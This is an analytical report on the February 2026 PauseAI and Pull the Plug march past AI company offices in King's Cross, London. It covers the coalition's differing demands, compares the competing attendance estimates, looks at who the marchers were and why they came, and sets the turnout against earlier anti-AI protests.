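# How the February 2026 King's Cross march compared with earlier anti-AI protests

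## The groups behind the march and what divided them

On Saturday 28 February 2026 a few hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, to demand limits on artificial intelligence. PauseAI (2026), one of the two main organisers, called it the largest ever protest specifically about AI. Whether that is true, and what the march shows about the movement's growth, depends on how it compares with other protests in size, location, demands and the groups that brought people.

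PauseAI's partner was Pull the Plug, a British group then a few months old. The two groups had different worries about AI, and campaigners with these differences had a history of opposing each other.

### What a pause means

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that spring but is now far behind it. When campaigners ask for a pause, they want developers to stop developing models more powerful than the ones that already exist. People could keep using the existing models.

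Campaigners normally want the halt to be global and backed by a treaty, because a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. PauseAI's proposal includes an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would decide when developers could safely train a stronger system. Its campaigners think governments could enforce such a treaty because so few companies supply the chips that the largest models need. The obvious objection is that China would refuse to stop. PauseAI's leaders reply that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, and they point to leading Chinese scientists who have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. Those signatures are decent evidence that some Chinese experts are worried, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would sign a treaty.

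A milder commitment, a pause in principle, does not itself stop any work. The head of an AI company only says publicly that they would support a pause if every other developer also stopped and somebody checked that they had.

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that takes no donations from Big Tech, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs continued. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They cited risks ranging from machine-made propaganda and extreme automation of jobs to a society-wide loss of control. The Institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure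 of how powerful the resulting model would be, which would have given regulators a quantity they could measure.

### PauseAI

Two months later Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. He had first become worried after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The group began as a server on the chat platform Discord and held its first protest that month, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Joseph Miller, director of the British chapter, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only he and fellow campaigner Alistair Stewart, who organised it, came to the chapter's first protest in 2023.

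The central legal body is Stichting PauseAI, a Dutch foundation dating from February 2024. It has charitable tax status and an unpaid board, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Meindertsma chairs the board. The chief executive is now Maxime Fournes, who spent twelve years in the AI industry before quitting over its dangers, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*.

By the time of the march, PauseAI had national chapters in more than 14 countries. PauseAI says they plan their own national strategy and typically have their own website and legal entity. During 2026 the global team began requiring every chapter to adopt a common set of values, public positions and rules of conduct. Chapters may add to these but may not contradict them, and the global team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. Within those limits, chapters decide most things for themselves.

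PauseAI UK and the French and German chapters belong to this federation. PauseAI US is independent of it and cooperates only informally with the other groups, although PauseAI's website lists the US director, Holly Elmore, alongside the heads of the other national groups. This matters when comparing protests because a PauseAI event in San Francisco and one in London can come from organisations with separate leaders and budgets.

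PauseAI and its British chapter have small budgets. PauseAI's leaders put its total spending between 2023 and mid-2026 at under $600,000, across more than 15 countries, and warned that the money would run out that October. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, including staff. The global organisation paid all of this until mid-2026, then expected the British chapter to find its own donors. An early appeal raised roughly £5,000 from individuals.

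Miller has said openly that, as a result, much of the money available to the chapter comes only on condition that the donors stay anonymous to the public. This is a weakness for a group that claims to speak for ordinary citizens, because a rival AI company or an investor betting against AI shares might have reasons to pay for protests. PauseAI UK has its board vet donors to address this, though outsiders still have to trust the board. Anyone who gives more than £10,000 must tell the chapter where the money comes from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI.

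### Pull the Plug and Assemble

According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They meant it to be a popular movement from the start.

Pull the Plug's name is slightly misleading. Its *About Us* says the campaigners are neither "against tech" nor "anti-AI". They want to end the control that a handful of American technology companies have over AI. To do this, they want the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out whatever those assemblies decide.

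A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population. The members hear evidence from experts, discuss it, and then make recommendations or decisions about policy. In 2020, six select committees of the UK parliament sponsored Climate Assembly UK, whose members recommended ways to reach net zero emissions by 2050 (Institute for Government, *Citizens' assemblies*).

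Those were recommendations, which politicians were free to ignore. Pull the Plug wants assemblies whose decisions bind the government, which is a far bigger demand. When the Institute for Government wrote its guide, neither Labour nor the Conservatives had officially endorsed using citizens' assemblies at all. Transformer noted that earlier movements on climate and economics had made the same demand with little success.

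Lurken's background probably explains why Pull the Plug settled on it anyway. The climate group Extinction Rebellion has three demands, one of which is that citizens should decide policy together through such assemblies. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the group who joined the march found its message closely aligned with all three.

The coalition also included Assemble, which focuses mainly on how Britain governs itself. Assemble funds local meetings where neighbours discuss how the country should be run, and it wants a "House of the People" to replace the House of Lords, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Different groups and organisations doing deliberative democracy* (2024). At the 2024 general election it backed 26 independent candidates, who won 60,000 votes in total, about 2,300 each. Around 100 people attended when the House of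 the People met in London in July 2025, and some 1,500 had taken part in Assemble's local meetings over the previous two years, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). Assemble is small, but it has more experience than either partner in running orderly discussions among strangers.

The march finished in a church hall in Bloomsbury, where Assemble ran a discussion for dozens of people, Real Media reported. PauseAI called this a "citizens' assembly-style" gathering, but the participants had chosen to join a protest about AI and were not picked by lot, so their conclusions could not represent the views of the British public.

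Smaller groups also supported the march. One of them, Mad Youth Organise, wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes.

### Safety campaigners and present-harms campaigners

PauseAI's members are mostly safety campaigners, meaning people who protest mainly about loss of control over AI and human extinction. They argue that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system would do what people want. If one escaped control, they say, the damage might be permanent and could include the death of everyone, so preventing that has to come before everything else. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer whom Ginnia Cheng interviewed for Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, put her studies at the University of Leicester on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within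 two years.

Present-harms campaigners, often called the AI ethics side, protest mainly about effects that people already feel, such as lost jobs, companies copying artists' work without permission, surveillance, and data centres' use of electricity and water. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* adds that these harms fall hardest on women, racialised people and trans people. The case for putting these harms first is that they are happening now, to people who can describe them, and that governments already know how to regulate many of them.

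The two sides' concerns are compatible in principle. Someone can fear extinction and also object to the theft of picture books, and both sides want to restrain the same few companies. They have mostly disagreed about which problems deserve attention. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of bias in AI systems, and others called the 2023 open letter sensationalist. They argued that its signatories had amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of the problems AI was already causing. Some sceptics go further and suspect that warnings of doom are a form of advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. Miller told Foot that he found this suspicion understandable but wrong, and that he wished the danger were a hoax.

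Safety campaigners have the opposite fear. They think a movement that takes up everything people dislike about AI may win some rules on copyright and data centres while the companies go on building systems that could kill everyone. PauseAI UK regards having its main demand in its name as a safeguard against that drift, and PauseAI's global leaders want to keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling. They campaign on jobs and autonomous weapons, which they consider serious in their own right, but they also see these subjects as a way to get people worried about extinction. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator might dislike having that loss used to draw attention to a different issue.

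The coalition's two demands, a pause and a binding citizens' assembly, could conflict, because the assembly's members could listen to all the evidence and then vote to let the companies continue. A committed safety campaigner would presumably still want the pause after such a vote. The coalition did not have to settle the point because it asked the government for both at once, as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports.

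The groups were also used to campaigning in different ways. People in AI safety have traditionally worked as insiders, with labs, research centres and think tanks, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), and many of PauseAI UK's members had never done grassroots campaigning before they joined. Lurken came out of a movement built on street protest, with its own style of speeches and its own list of enemies. One marcher who had come because of extinction judged afterwards, in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, that the event had mostly been about the badness of billionaire tech bosses, whatever its stated purpose, and half regretted having added to the headcount. Pull the Plug's side called the event the March Against the Machines, while PauseAI UK lists it among its achievements as the March for AI Safety.

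Still, the groups had more in common than the labels suggest. PauseAI wants frontier development to stop until AI is both safe and under democratic control, and democratic control is Pull the Plug's whole subject. Pull the Plug cited experts on an early version of its website who fear what would happen if AI went rogue after becoming part of essential infrastructure. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners should not pit one set of concerns against the other. In his speech outside Google DeepMind, Fournes admitted that the groups disagreed about plenty but said they had all concluded that AI development should slow down.

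The groups did not repeat the joint march in the autumn. According to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, PauseAI held its own rally on 21 November 2026 and Pull the Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December. Pull the Plug had, however, invited any organisation with concerns about AI to join it.

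## The march of 28 February 2026 and how many people took part

According to its sign-up form, Pull the Plug planned the joint march to run from noon to four o'clock, starting outside York House on Pentonville Road, where OpenAI has its London office. The organisers promised on PauseAI's event page that the march would be legal, non-violent and open to families, and said they had discussed it with the police. The day was cold and windy.

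### From Pentonville Road to Bloomsbury

Lloyd Evans (2026) gave the most detailed account of the route in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column for The Spectator. He put the number of activists at the opening rally at 100. A young woman with a microphone asked them whether they trusted the tech bros with their data, congratulated them on joining the largest march of its kind and reminded them about the free meal. She was presumably Lydia, the host whom Transformer's reporter saw warming up the crowd at each stop.

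The crowd then walked into a bus lane, deliberately, according to Evans, and headed downhill towards King's Cross with a number 73 bus following slowly behind. Near Euston Road the marchers blocked three lanes of traffic. Evans saw an ambulance stuck in the jam for a few minutes with its lights and siren on, and thought nobody cared. Transformer's friendlier report mentions only that the march briefly stopped traffic on a major road. A cycle-rickshaw carried the loudspeakers at the back of the march, and was probably the source of the Daft Punk that Transformer's reporter heard from there.

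The marchers turned into York Way, spread across the northbound lane and arrived at Meta, where six security guards in red uniforms had lined up across the entrance. Their manager moved around taking photographs. There were speeches at every stop, on subjects ranging from autonomous weapons to corporate monopolies, and Evans noticed people chatting during one of them. Outside Google DeepMind, other guards ordered people back from the doors, and one told Evans to move to a spot six inches behind him. The last of the four offices was Google's own, where two more people spoke.

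Some people saw the march go by, although one marcher, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, found it "a bit daft" to walk past offices closed for the weekend when nobody was about. Diners in a burger restaurant stopped eating to stare. A lawyer in his thirties who had seen the march walked beside Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer and asked her what the demands were. He admitted that he was worried about his own job, then left.

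The march ended at St George the Martyr Church in Queen Square, Bloomsbury, where the organisers served rice and hot drinks. Assemble then ran a discussion in which people sat in small groups at about a dozen tables and talked about what worried them about AI and what should be done about it. A spokesperson from each table reported to the room, and one person then summarised the reports. One table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI chat buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Real Media reported that the participants also worked on a strategy for building the movement, which Pull the Plug would promote over the following months.

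### The head counts

Every attendance figure for the day is an estimate, because the march had no tickets or entry count. Besides those already quoted, MIT Technology Review gave an estimate of a couple of hundred. The marcher who half regretted adding to the headcount, writing on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who fear AI, guessed about 300, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500. Salleh (2026), in the mailing list *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, passed on a text headed "XR UK" that gave the number of people gathering outside OpenAI as nearly 300. Joseph Miller also gave a figure in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), his review of the chapter's work.

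| Source | Figure | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Evans, The Spectator | 100 | People at the opening rally |
| MIT Technology Review | A couple of hundred | People at the march |
| Real Media | Around a couple of hundred | People who visited the four offices |
| *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* | A few hundred | People "out for" the march |
| Text forwarded by Salleh | Nearly 300 | People gathered outside OpenAI |
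| Participant on LessWrong | About 300 (80% range 200 to 500) | People who "showed up" |
| Transformer | About 300 | People present at the peak |
| Miller, PauseAI UK | Around 300 | People marching, roughly at the peak |
| PauseAI, press release | More than 300 | People who marched |
| Pull the Plug, quoted by Transformer | 500 | Everyone over the whole day, including the discussion |
| Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer | "Thousands" | People marching |

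Some of these figures can all be right because they measure different things. An opening count covers the people who have arrived by the time the speeches start and leaves out anyone who joins later. Peak attendance is the largest number present at any one moment. A whole-day count includes everyone who took part at any point, so it can't be smaller than the peak and may be much larger. The lawyer who walked beside the Extinction Rebellion volunteer for a few minutes could reasonably be included in a whole-day count, but he would add to the peak only if he was there at the busiest moment.

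Late arrivals might therefore explain why Evans saw 100 people at the rally when the march reached 300. They don't explain the text that Salleh forwarded, which puts nearly 300 at the same spot. Either Evans made his estimate early, or whoever wrote that text gave a figure for the whole march as the number at the starting point. The second seems quite likely in a short summary written afterwards. Evans gave no later figure, so his estimate doesn't show how many people were walking by the time they reached Google.

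Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is harder to reconcile with a peak of 300. If both are correct, 200 people took part in the day but were missing at its busiest moment. The discussion in the church hall can't account for that many. Real Media saw dozens of people there, and the LessWrong participant described about a dozen tables, with six people at one of them, which would make roughly 70 in the room. Most of those had presumably marched, but even if none had, another 130 people would have had to come and go during a few hours on a cold afternoon. That is possible, but it is a lot of turnover for a march this size. It seems likelier that Pull the Plug estimated generously or that the peak was somewhat above 300.

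When a reader questioned his figures, Miller replied that PauseAI was being "reasonably conservative" with 300, because Pull the Plug had estimated 500. He said in the same reply that PauseAI's attendance figures tend to reflect the most people present at one time, whereas Transformer reported the 500 as a total for the day. A high total for the day is only weak evidence about the peak, so the 500 doesn't show that 300 was conservative.

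### What the counters could see, and what they wanted

The King's Cross figures only partly fit the usual pattern after a demonstration, as Watson and Yip described it in *How many were there when it mattered?* (2011). In that pattern, one side raises the number to justify the cause, the other lowers it to weaken the cause, and journalists fall somewhere in the middle.

PauseAI had an obvious reason to count high. It had forecast a record on its event page, the host had announced one at the opening rally, and PauseAI claimed it in a press release dated the day of the march. Miller also asked readers for donations in his later review. But he used the review to set a target too, a protest at least twice as large as February's, and an inflated February figure would make that target harder to hit. Organisers who want to exaggerate also don't usually lower their number, as PauseAI did from "more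 than 300" in the press release to "around 300" in the review, or say that even the lower number is highly uncertain, as Miller told his questioner.

Evans, by contrast, had reason to report a small crowd, because his column portrays the protest as feeble and miserable. He also wrote for an issue dated seven weeks after the event, and his figure of 100 is suspiciously round. Real Media's figure of a couple of hundred is more useful because its reporter clearly supported the march and had good reason to report a big turnout.

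The many figures near 300 may not be independent, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it appears. Transformer attributed its number to an estimate without naming the source, which could well have been the organisers. The LessWrong participant is a friend of PauseAI UK's deputy director, showed her the post before publishing it, and may have already known PauseAI's figure. That participant had little wish to flatter the march, but even an honest person who has heard "300" will find it hard to arrive at a different number.

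People inside the march were also poorly placed to judge its size. New Statesman's *How can you tell how big a protest march is?* (2019) warned that people naturally overestimate even fairly small crowds from the middle of them, and suggested comparing a crowd with the capacity of a standard British cinema, about 250 people. On the middle estimates, the King's Cross marchers would have filled one cinema, with perhaps a few dozen people left over.

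Miller said the crowd had grown too large for anyone to see all of it at once from where they were. As a rough estimate, 300 people walking in a lane three metres wide, with a square metre each, form a column 100 metres long. Real marchers probably need more room, because moving crowds spread out more than standing ones, as the crowd scientist Keith Still told Full Fact for *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* When a column that long goes round a corner, somebody near the front, where the Extinction Rebellion volunteer was walking beside the stewards, has to guess at the rest.

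### No police figure and no count from photographs

A police estimate would be a helpful but imperfect check. The Metropolitan Police told Full Fact, for *Did police estimate three million people attended the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ march?*, that it bases its estimates on officers on the ground, CCTV, helicopter footage and its experience of earlier events. In response to a freedom of information request about a pro-Palestine march in November 2023, it gave a figure of about 300,000, compared with the organisers' 800,000, and explained that such numbers are approximations to help its commanders and are not meant to be precise.

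The gap between organisers' counts and outside estimates can be much wider than that. Four weeks after the King's Cross march, the Together Alliance, a coalition against the far right, marched through London and claimed more than half a million people, while police put the number nearer 50,000, according to Positive News' *‘People want a different vision of society’*. PauseAI and Pull the Plug were restrained by comparison. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is about two and a half times reporters' lowest estimates for the march, partly because it covers the whole day rather than the march alone.

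No police figure for attendance at the King's Cross march appears to be public. The Metropolitan Police's *Update ahead of public order policing this weekend*, published the following week, reviewed protests from the weekend of the march but discussed only demonstrations about Iran, where war had just broken out. The omission doesn't indicate how many people marched, though it may mean that commanders had few concerns about a crowd of this size.

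No one seems to have published a count from photographs either. PauseAI put pictures and video from the day online, so someone could still make one. A single photograph would give an undercount if it missed the back of the column, and adding several together would risk counting the same people twice. An unbroken video from a fixed point on the route would work best, since each marcher would pass the camera once.

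### A few hundred, and not thousands

Sign-ups provide another rough check, one that does not depend on anyone's view of the crowd. The reader who questioned Miller's figures counted 227 registrations on PauseAI's page, and Pull the Plug had a separate form. Miller replied that PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug, so the two lists together had at most about 450 names, with anyone on both counted twice. The same reader estimated that about three quarters of those who registered for a PauseAI protest in June 2025 came. At that rate, at most 340 registered people would have come in February, plus anyone who had not registered.

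The evidence best supports a peak attendance of between 200 and 350. Three hundred is a fair estimate but may be a little high, because many of the people who repeated that figure may have taken it from the organisers, and two reporters saw only a couple of hundred people. The total over the whole day may have been higher, approaching 500. The peak is the right figure for comparisons with PauseAI's other protests, because PauseAI's figures for those are roughly peak counts.

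"Thousands" would mean at least 2,000 people, nearly six times the top of that range for the peak. In a three-metre lane, with a square metre each, they would have formed a column more than 650 metres long and taken about eleven minutes to pass any point at a slow walk. Transformer's reporter saw traffic stop briefly, and even Evans, who had no wish to play down the nuisance, said the ambulance waited only a few minutes. The marchers may have spread over more than one lane at the junction, so this test alone can't rule out the figure. The organisers' own numbers are much stronger evidence against it. PauseAI and Pull the Plug wanted a record and had the most to gain from a crowd of thousands, but neither claimed more than 500.

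## Who came, and which group brought them

On its sign-up page, PauseAI advertised the march as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups. The February peak of about 300 is hard to compare with the turnout at PauseAI's earlier protests, because some of the marchers came for Pull the Plug or one of the smaller groups and might never have joined a protest that PauseAI ran alone. The more of these marchers there were, the less the turnout reflects PauseAI's own growth.

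No one appears to have surveyed the marchers. The evidence comes from placards, chants, speeches, a few interviews and the sign-up lists.

### What the marchers were worried about

Artists were easy to find at the march. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators. One said AI was scraping her community's work and replacing its members, and she had spent six hours making a flag on which she called AI "the thief of everything". A musician named Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. Several people thought most uses of AI were frivolous, such as making memes, and worried that relying on it would harm people's ability to think.

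Data centres and their use of water also came up often. Global Action Plan, which coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around the UK that weekend, supported the march. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer heard similar worries about nature, and met teachers, artists, programmers and writers who feared for their livelihoods. Others told her that AI systems were appearing in schools, workplaces and public services before anyone had asked whether people wanted them. She brought up data centres herself when the passing lawyer asked about her fears, so her own interests may have steered some of these conversations.

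Some marchers were worried about human extinction too. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, told Transformer that he doubted current models had anything like catastrophic capabilities, but the speed of progress alarmed him. His main fear was being turned into a paperclip, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything, including people, to make more.

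The marchers who were asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon hadn't been following it, though the reporter had expected everyone to be talking about it. The dispute ended with OpenAI replacing Anthropic as the AI supplier for the US military's classified systems. Transformer concluded that the call to march had reached well beyond people who follow AI news. That seems right, although a handful of interviews can't show how far beyond.

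The speeches were just as mixed. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a £1.5 billion case against Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Real Media reported that Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, said planned data centres had requested 50 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 45 gigawatts the whole UK used at its peak on the coldest day of that February. Evans heard whistles and boos when an energy speaker, presumably Stoneham, predicted more fossil fuels and nuclear power.

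It was mainly the speakers at the microphone who mentioned children. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and got a loud "no" each time. In PauseAI's press release, a Pull the Plug spokesperson also complained that politicians were giving AI the power to hurt children without asking the public.

### Equal numbers or three to one

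In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller wrote that the march had represented PauseAI and Pull the Plug "in equal numbers". Another marcher, commenting under *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, guessed that Pull the Plug marchers outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one. In a crowd of 300, PauseAI would have had 150 marchers by Miller's account and about 75 by the commenter's.

The commenter based the guess on estimates from sign-ups on Luma, the events site PauseAI used, and said it matched what they saw on the day. But the Luma page listed only PauseAI's registrations, so anyone using it had to guess how many people the other groups would bring.

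If about three quarters of the 227 people on PauseAI's final list came, PauseAI brought about 170 marchers. It would have brought 75 only if a third of those registered had turned up. The commenter didn't show any working, so this is speculation, but they may have looked at the page early, since at one point before the march it showed only 92 people going. Three quarters of 92 is 69, which is close to 75, a quarter of 300.

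A three-to-one ratio also requires 225 marchers from Pull the Plug's side. Miller said that Pull the Plug had fewer sign-ups than PauseAI, so almost everyone on its list would have had to come, or many people must have come without registering. The second is plausible. The commenter's partner's mother, who had been involved with Extinction Rebellion for a while, noticed what she called the "rent-a-mob crowd", meaning people who go to every left-wing protest, and they might well not register. But she had been to earlier PauseAI protests, and anyone who knows the regulars by sight can mistake PauseAI's new recruits for another group's supporters.

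The placards give some support to Miller. The participant who wrote the main post thought about half were in PauseAI's orange and black or carried similar messages, a third were Pull the Plug's, and the rest were made by individuals. But organisers handed out placards, so the proportions partly depend on how many each group had printed. The participant, for example, carried a PauseAI placard despite having had little to do with the group before.

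At the participant's table in the church hall, three people were mostly worried about extinction and three were mostly worried about other things. This is very weak evidence about the marchers as a whole, because the table was small and wasn't chosen at random. Even if only a quarter of the marchers had cared mainly about extinction, about one in six randomly chosen tables of six would have included at least three of them.

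"Equal numbers" is also vague. If 60 of the 300 marchers came with Assemble, Mad Youth Organise or no group, and the two main groups split the rest, each would have brought 120. If instead 60 people came for both main groups and everyone else divided evenly between them, each group could claim 180. Miller told his questioner, in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK*, that 150 was a bit low for PauseAI because many people were there for both groups.

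Miller was raising money when he wrote this, so he had a reason to give a high estimate of PauseAI's share. He also conceded that 300 could overstate PauseAI's growth, because the protest was joint. The sign-ups are better evidence than either side's impressions, and they are consistent with PauseAI having brought roughly half the marchers, or 120 to 180 people. The commenter's figure looks too low, because it would mean that PauseAI brought no more people than the 75 or so whom Miller's questioner counted at its protest the previous June.

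### Complaints from both directions

PauseAI's members made up half the crowd, but their concerns didn't necessarily get half the attention. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes a participant who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone but is otherwise fairly optimistic about the technology and dismisses worries about its water use. This participant had to listen to speeches about monopolies, companies' duties to shareholders and nuclear-powered data centres. The participant happily joined in when people chanted that they wanted a pause because they didn't want to die, but was less keen on "Stop the slop", a complaint about low-quality AI content, and was infuriated by a chant telling CEOs and "techbros" to get back in the basement.

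The participant blamed the choice of speakers, arguing that speakers set a protest's tone more than individual marchers do. The participant guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller groups had picked most of the speakers. The discussion afterwards had a similar problem, because extinction was the main worry for half of the participant's table but became the first item on a long list in the summary to the room.

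Not everyone heard the same chants, though. Evans described a student of about 19 starting a chant that everyone would die if companies built "Big AI", and the marchers taking it up enthusiastically. Another marcher started a similar chant near the front on the way to the church hall, with some success, and concluded from the post that its author had never heard it. The column was 100 metres long, so a person's impression of the mood must have depended partly on where they were walking.

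The problem predates Pull the Plug. Another commenter recalled a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024 where the most talented speaker by far, they said, was a woman condemning AI companies' violence against Palestinians. The commenter thought this was because protest is a left-wing medium and people who worry about superintelligence aren't used to it. After the February march, PauseAI UK's members tried to correct the tone. They argued at length in their group chat about whether the word "techbro" did more harm than good, and those who wanted to drop it seem to have won.

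A marcher on the left had almost the opposite complaint, objecting in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that speakers and organisers had hyped AI by calling it transformative and suggesting how great it could be with moderation. The writer saw "AI" as a marketing term for many different technologies, often put to bad uses, and thought talk of doom was far removed from where most people encounter them. Asking technology companies to show their morality by accepting regulation also seemed futile to the writer, because the system they operate in rewards them for behaving as they do.

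The point about everyday experience is fair for a movement that wants to recruit the public. The charge of hype is weaker, because talk of AI's power may still be true even if it helps sell AI, and campaigners who believe it can hardly leave it out.

The complaint about extinction fits the reported speeches better than the other complaint does. Kent and Stoneham spoke about subjects that would have suited a general protest against big technology companies, while PauseAI's own leaders gave most of the warnings about existential risk. But the left-wing marcher also thought the speakers were unrepresentative of the crowd, which seemed to the marcher more mixed and more promising than they were.

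### Whether to march together

The organisers thought the mixture was worth it. Lurken told Transformer that the two sides needed to come together to make an impact.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer gave the disappointed participant a blunter defence of the march: "Number went up. Dilution cost was low." The volunteer largely accepted the participant's description of the day, but said the march was aimed at the general public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them. Most people have barely thought about superintelligence. The volunteer argued that someone who already fears losing control over their own life to AI could come to worry about humanity losing control altogether.

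Joint organising certainly increased turnout, since on any of the estimates above PauseAI alone would have had a much smaller march. It is harder to measure how many people it put off, because a head count doesn't include those who stay away. The participant still felt broadly positive about PauseAI, but would probably skip another protest it organised jointly with a group they disliked.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a related case for a wider movement after a violent attack that PauseAI had condemned. It suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community warning of extinction before it had built a broadly appealing coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action.

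Elmore had already called for a broad movement in 2024, and described her organisation, PauseAI US, as a coalition of people who wanted to pause frontier AI training for any reason. It included artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. Elmore's main fear was human extinction, but she thought the feud between the ethics and safety camps made little sense, because both would benefit if companies stopped building more powerful models.

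Elmore's argument supports only part of what happened in London. Everyone in her coalition wanted a pause, even if they disagreed about why. People could march with Pull the Plug in February without wanting one, since its own demand was for citizens' assemblies. PauseAI responded by keeping its own sign-up page and demand, which kept its written message distinct but could do little about what people heard from the loudspeakers.

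There is also some reason to doubt that other worries lead people to PauseAI. Some months before the march, an organiser who had spent about a year at its global body concluded that recruiting people through such worries was harder than expected. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI had shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Picture-book illustrators did join the King's Cross march, which PauseAI helped to run, but they may have come because of Pull the Plug.

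A narrower message can also attract people. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) described joining a San Francisco march in July 2026 because it had one clear demand, that the head of every major AI lab commit to a pause in principle. Sloan would not have joined a march about the diffuse idea that AI is bad. Sloan put the crowd in the low hundreds, about the same size as the London march.

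When the London groups marched separately at the end of the year, PauseAI drew around 1,000 people, according to Mills. For the December march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. People coming mainly out of concern about extinction would have had to pick "Other".

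## Turnout at earlier protests and the claim to be the largest

Before February 2026, protests against frontier AI were usually small enough for a reporter to count everyone present, so the early figures that exist are often more reliable than any for King's Cross. But nobody seems to have published a figure for most of these protests, so anyone testing PauseAI's claim to the record has to work from incomplete figures.

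### The first year

PauseAI's list of its early protests starts with one outside Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May 2023. Miller remembers only two people there, himself and Stewart. They set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Miller gave Foot his figure more than three years later, and it may describe only one of the four days.

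On 23 May, five people protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels (Volpicelli, 2023, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*). They included a robotics student and an employee of a Dutch foundation that studies threats to human survival. PauseAI's Discord server had about 140 members by then, though most presumably lived far from Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* calls this the group's first public action, but the group's own list of protests dates the London protest and another outside OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier.

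PauseAI lists seven more protests that summer, four in London and one each in New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands, but gives no attendance figures for them. Campaign for AI Safety, another group, described speeches and flyers at the Dutch protest, which was in The Hague. In September, Elmore held her first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. PauseAI lists it as not officially a PauseAI event.

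The first larger protest took place on 21 October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. PauseAI's supporters advertised it in a forum post, *TOMORROW*, which listed seven cities: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. Someone who attended in San Francisco commented afterwards that 30 to 40 people had come. The commenter already knew about 80% of them from the local rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment communities, so only six to eight were strangers. The commenter didn't think the idea of a pause had yet produced an independent protest movement.

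No comparable count seems to exist for the other six cities, or for the protest outside the summit itself at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Rowley (2023), who went there, reports seeing tens of police officers in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, but doesn't say how many protesters there were. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* mentions only a "small group", which the police may well have outnumbered.

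In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller later recalled that when he began spending most of his time on the chapter, around the middle of 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. If he was right, and if he counted both as the chapter's own, the October 2023 protest in London and the one at Bletchley each drew fewer than 50. He would be unlikely to give 50 as the limit if the largest had drawn only 20, so at least one of the British protests with no headcount probably had 30 or 40 people.

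### 2024 and 2025

On 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco as its employees were going home, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. PauseAI organised the protest with No AGI, a group that opposes ever building artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. PauseAI had therefore already shared a protest, with another group's supporters included in the turnout, before King's Cross. Unlike at King's Cross, though, the other group's supporters were also worried mainly about advanced AI.

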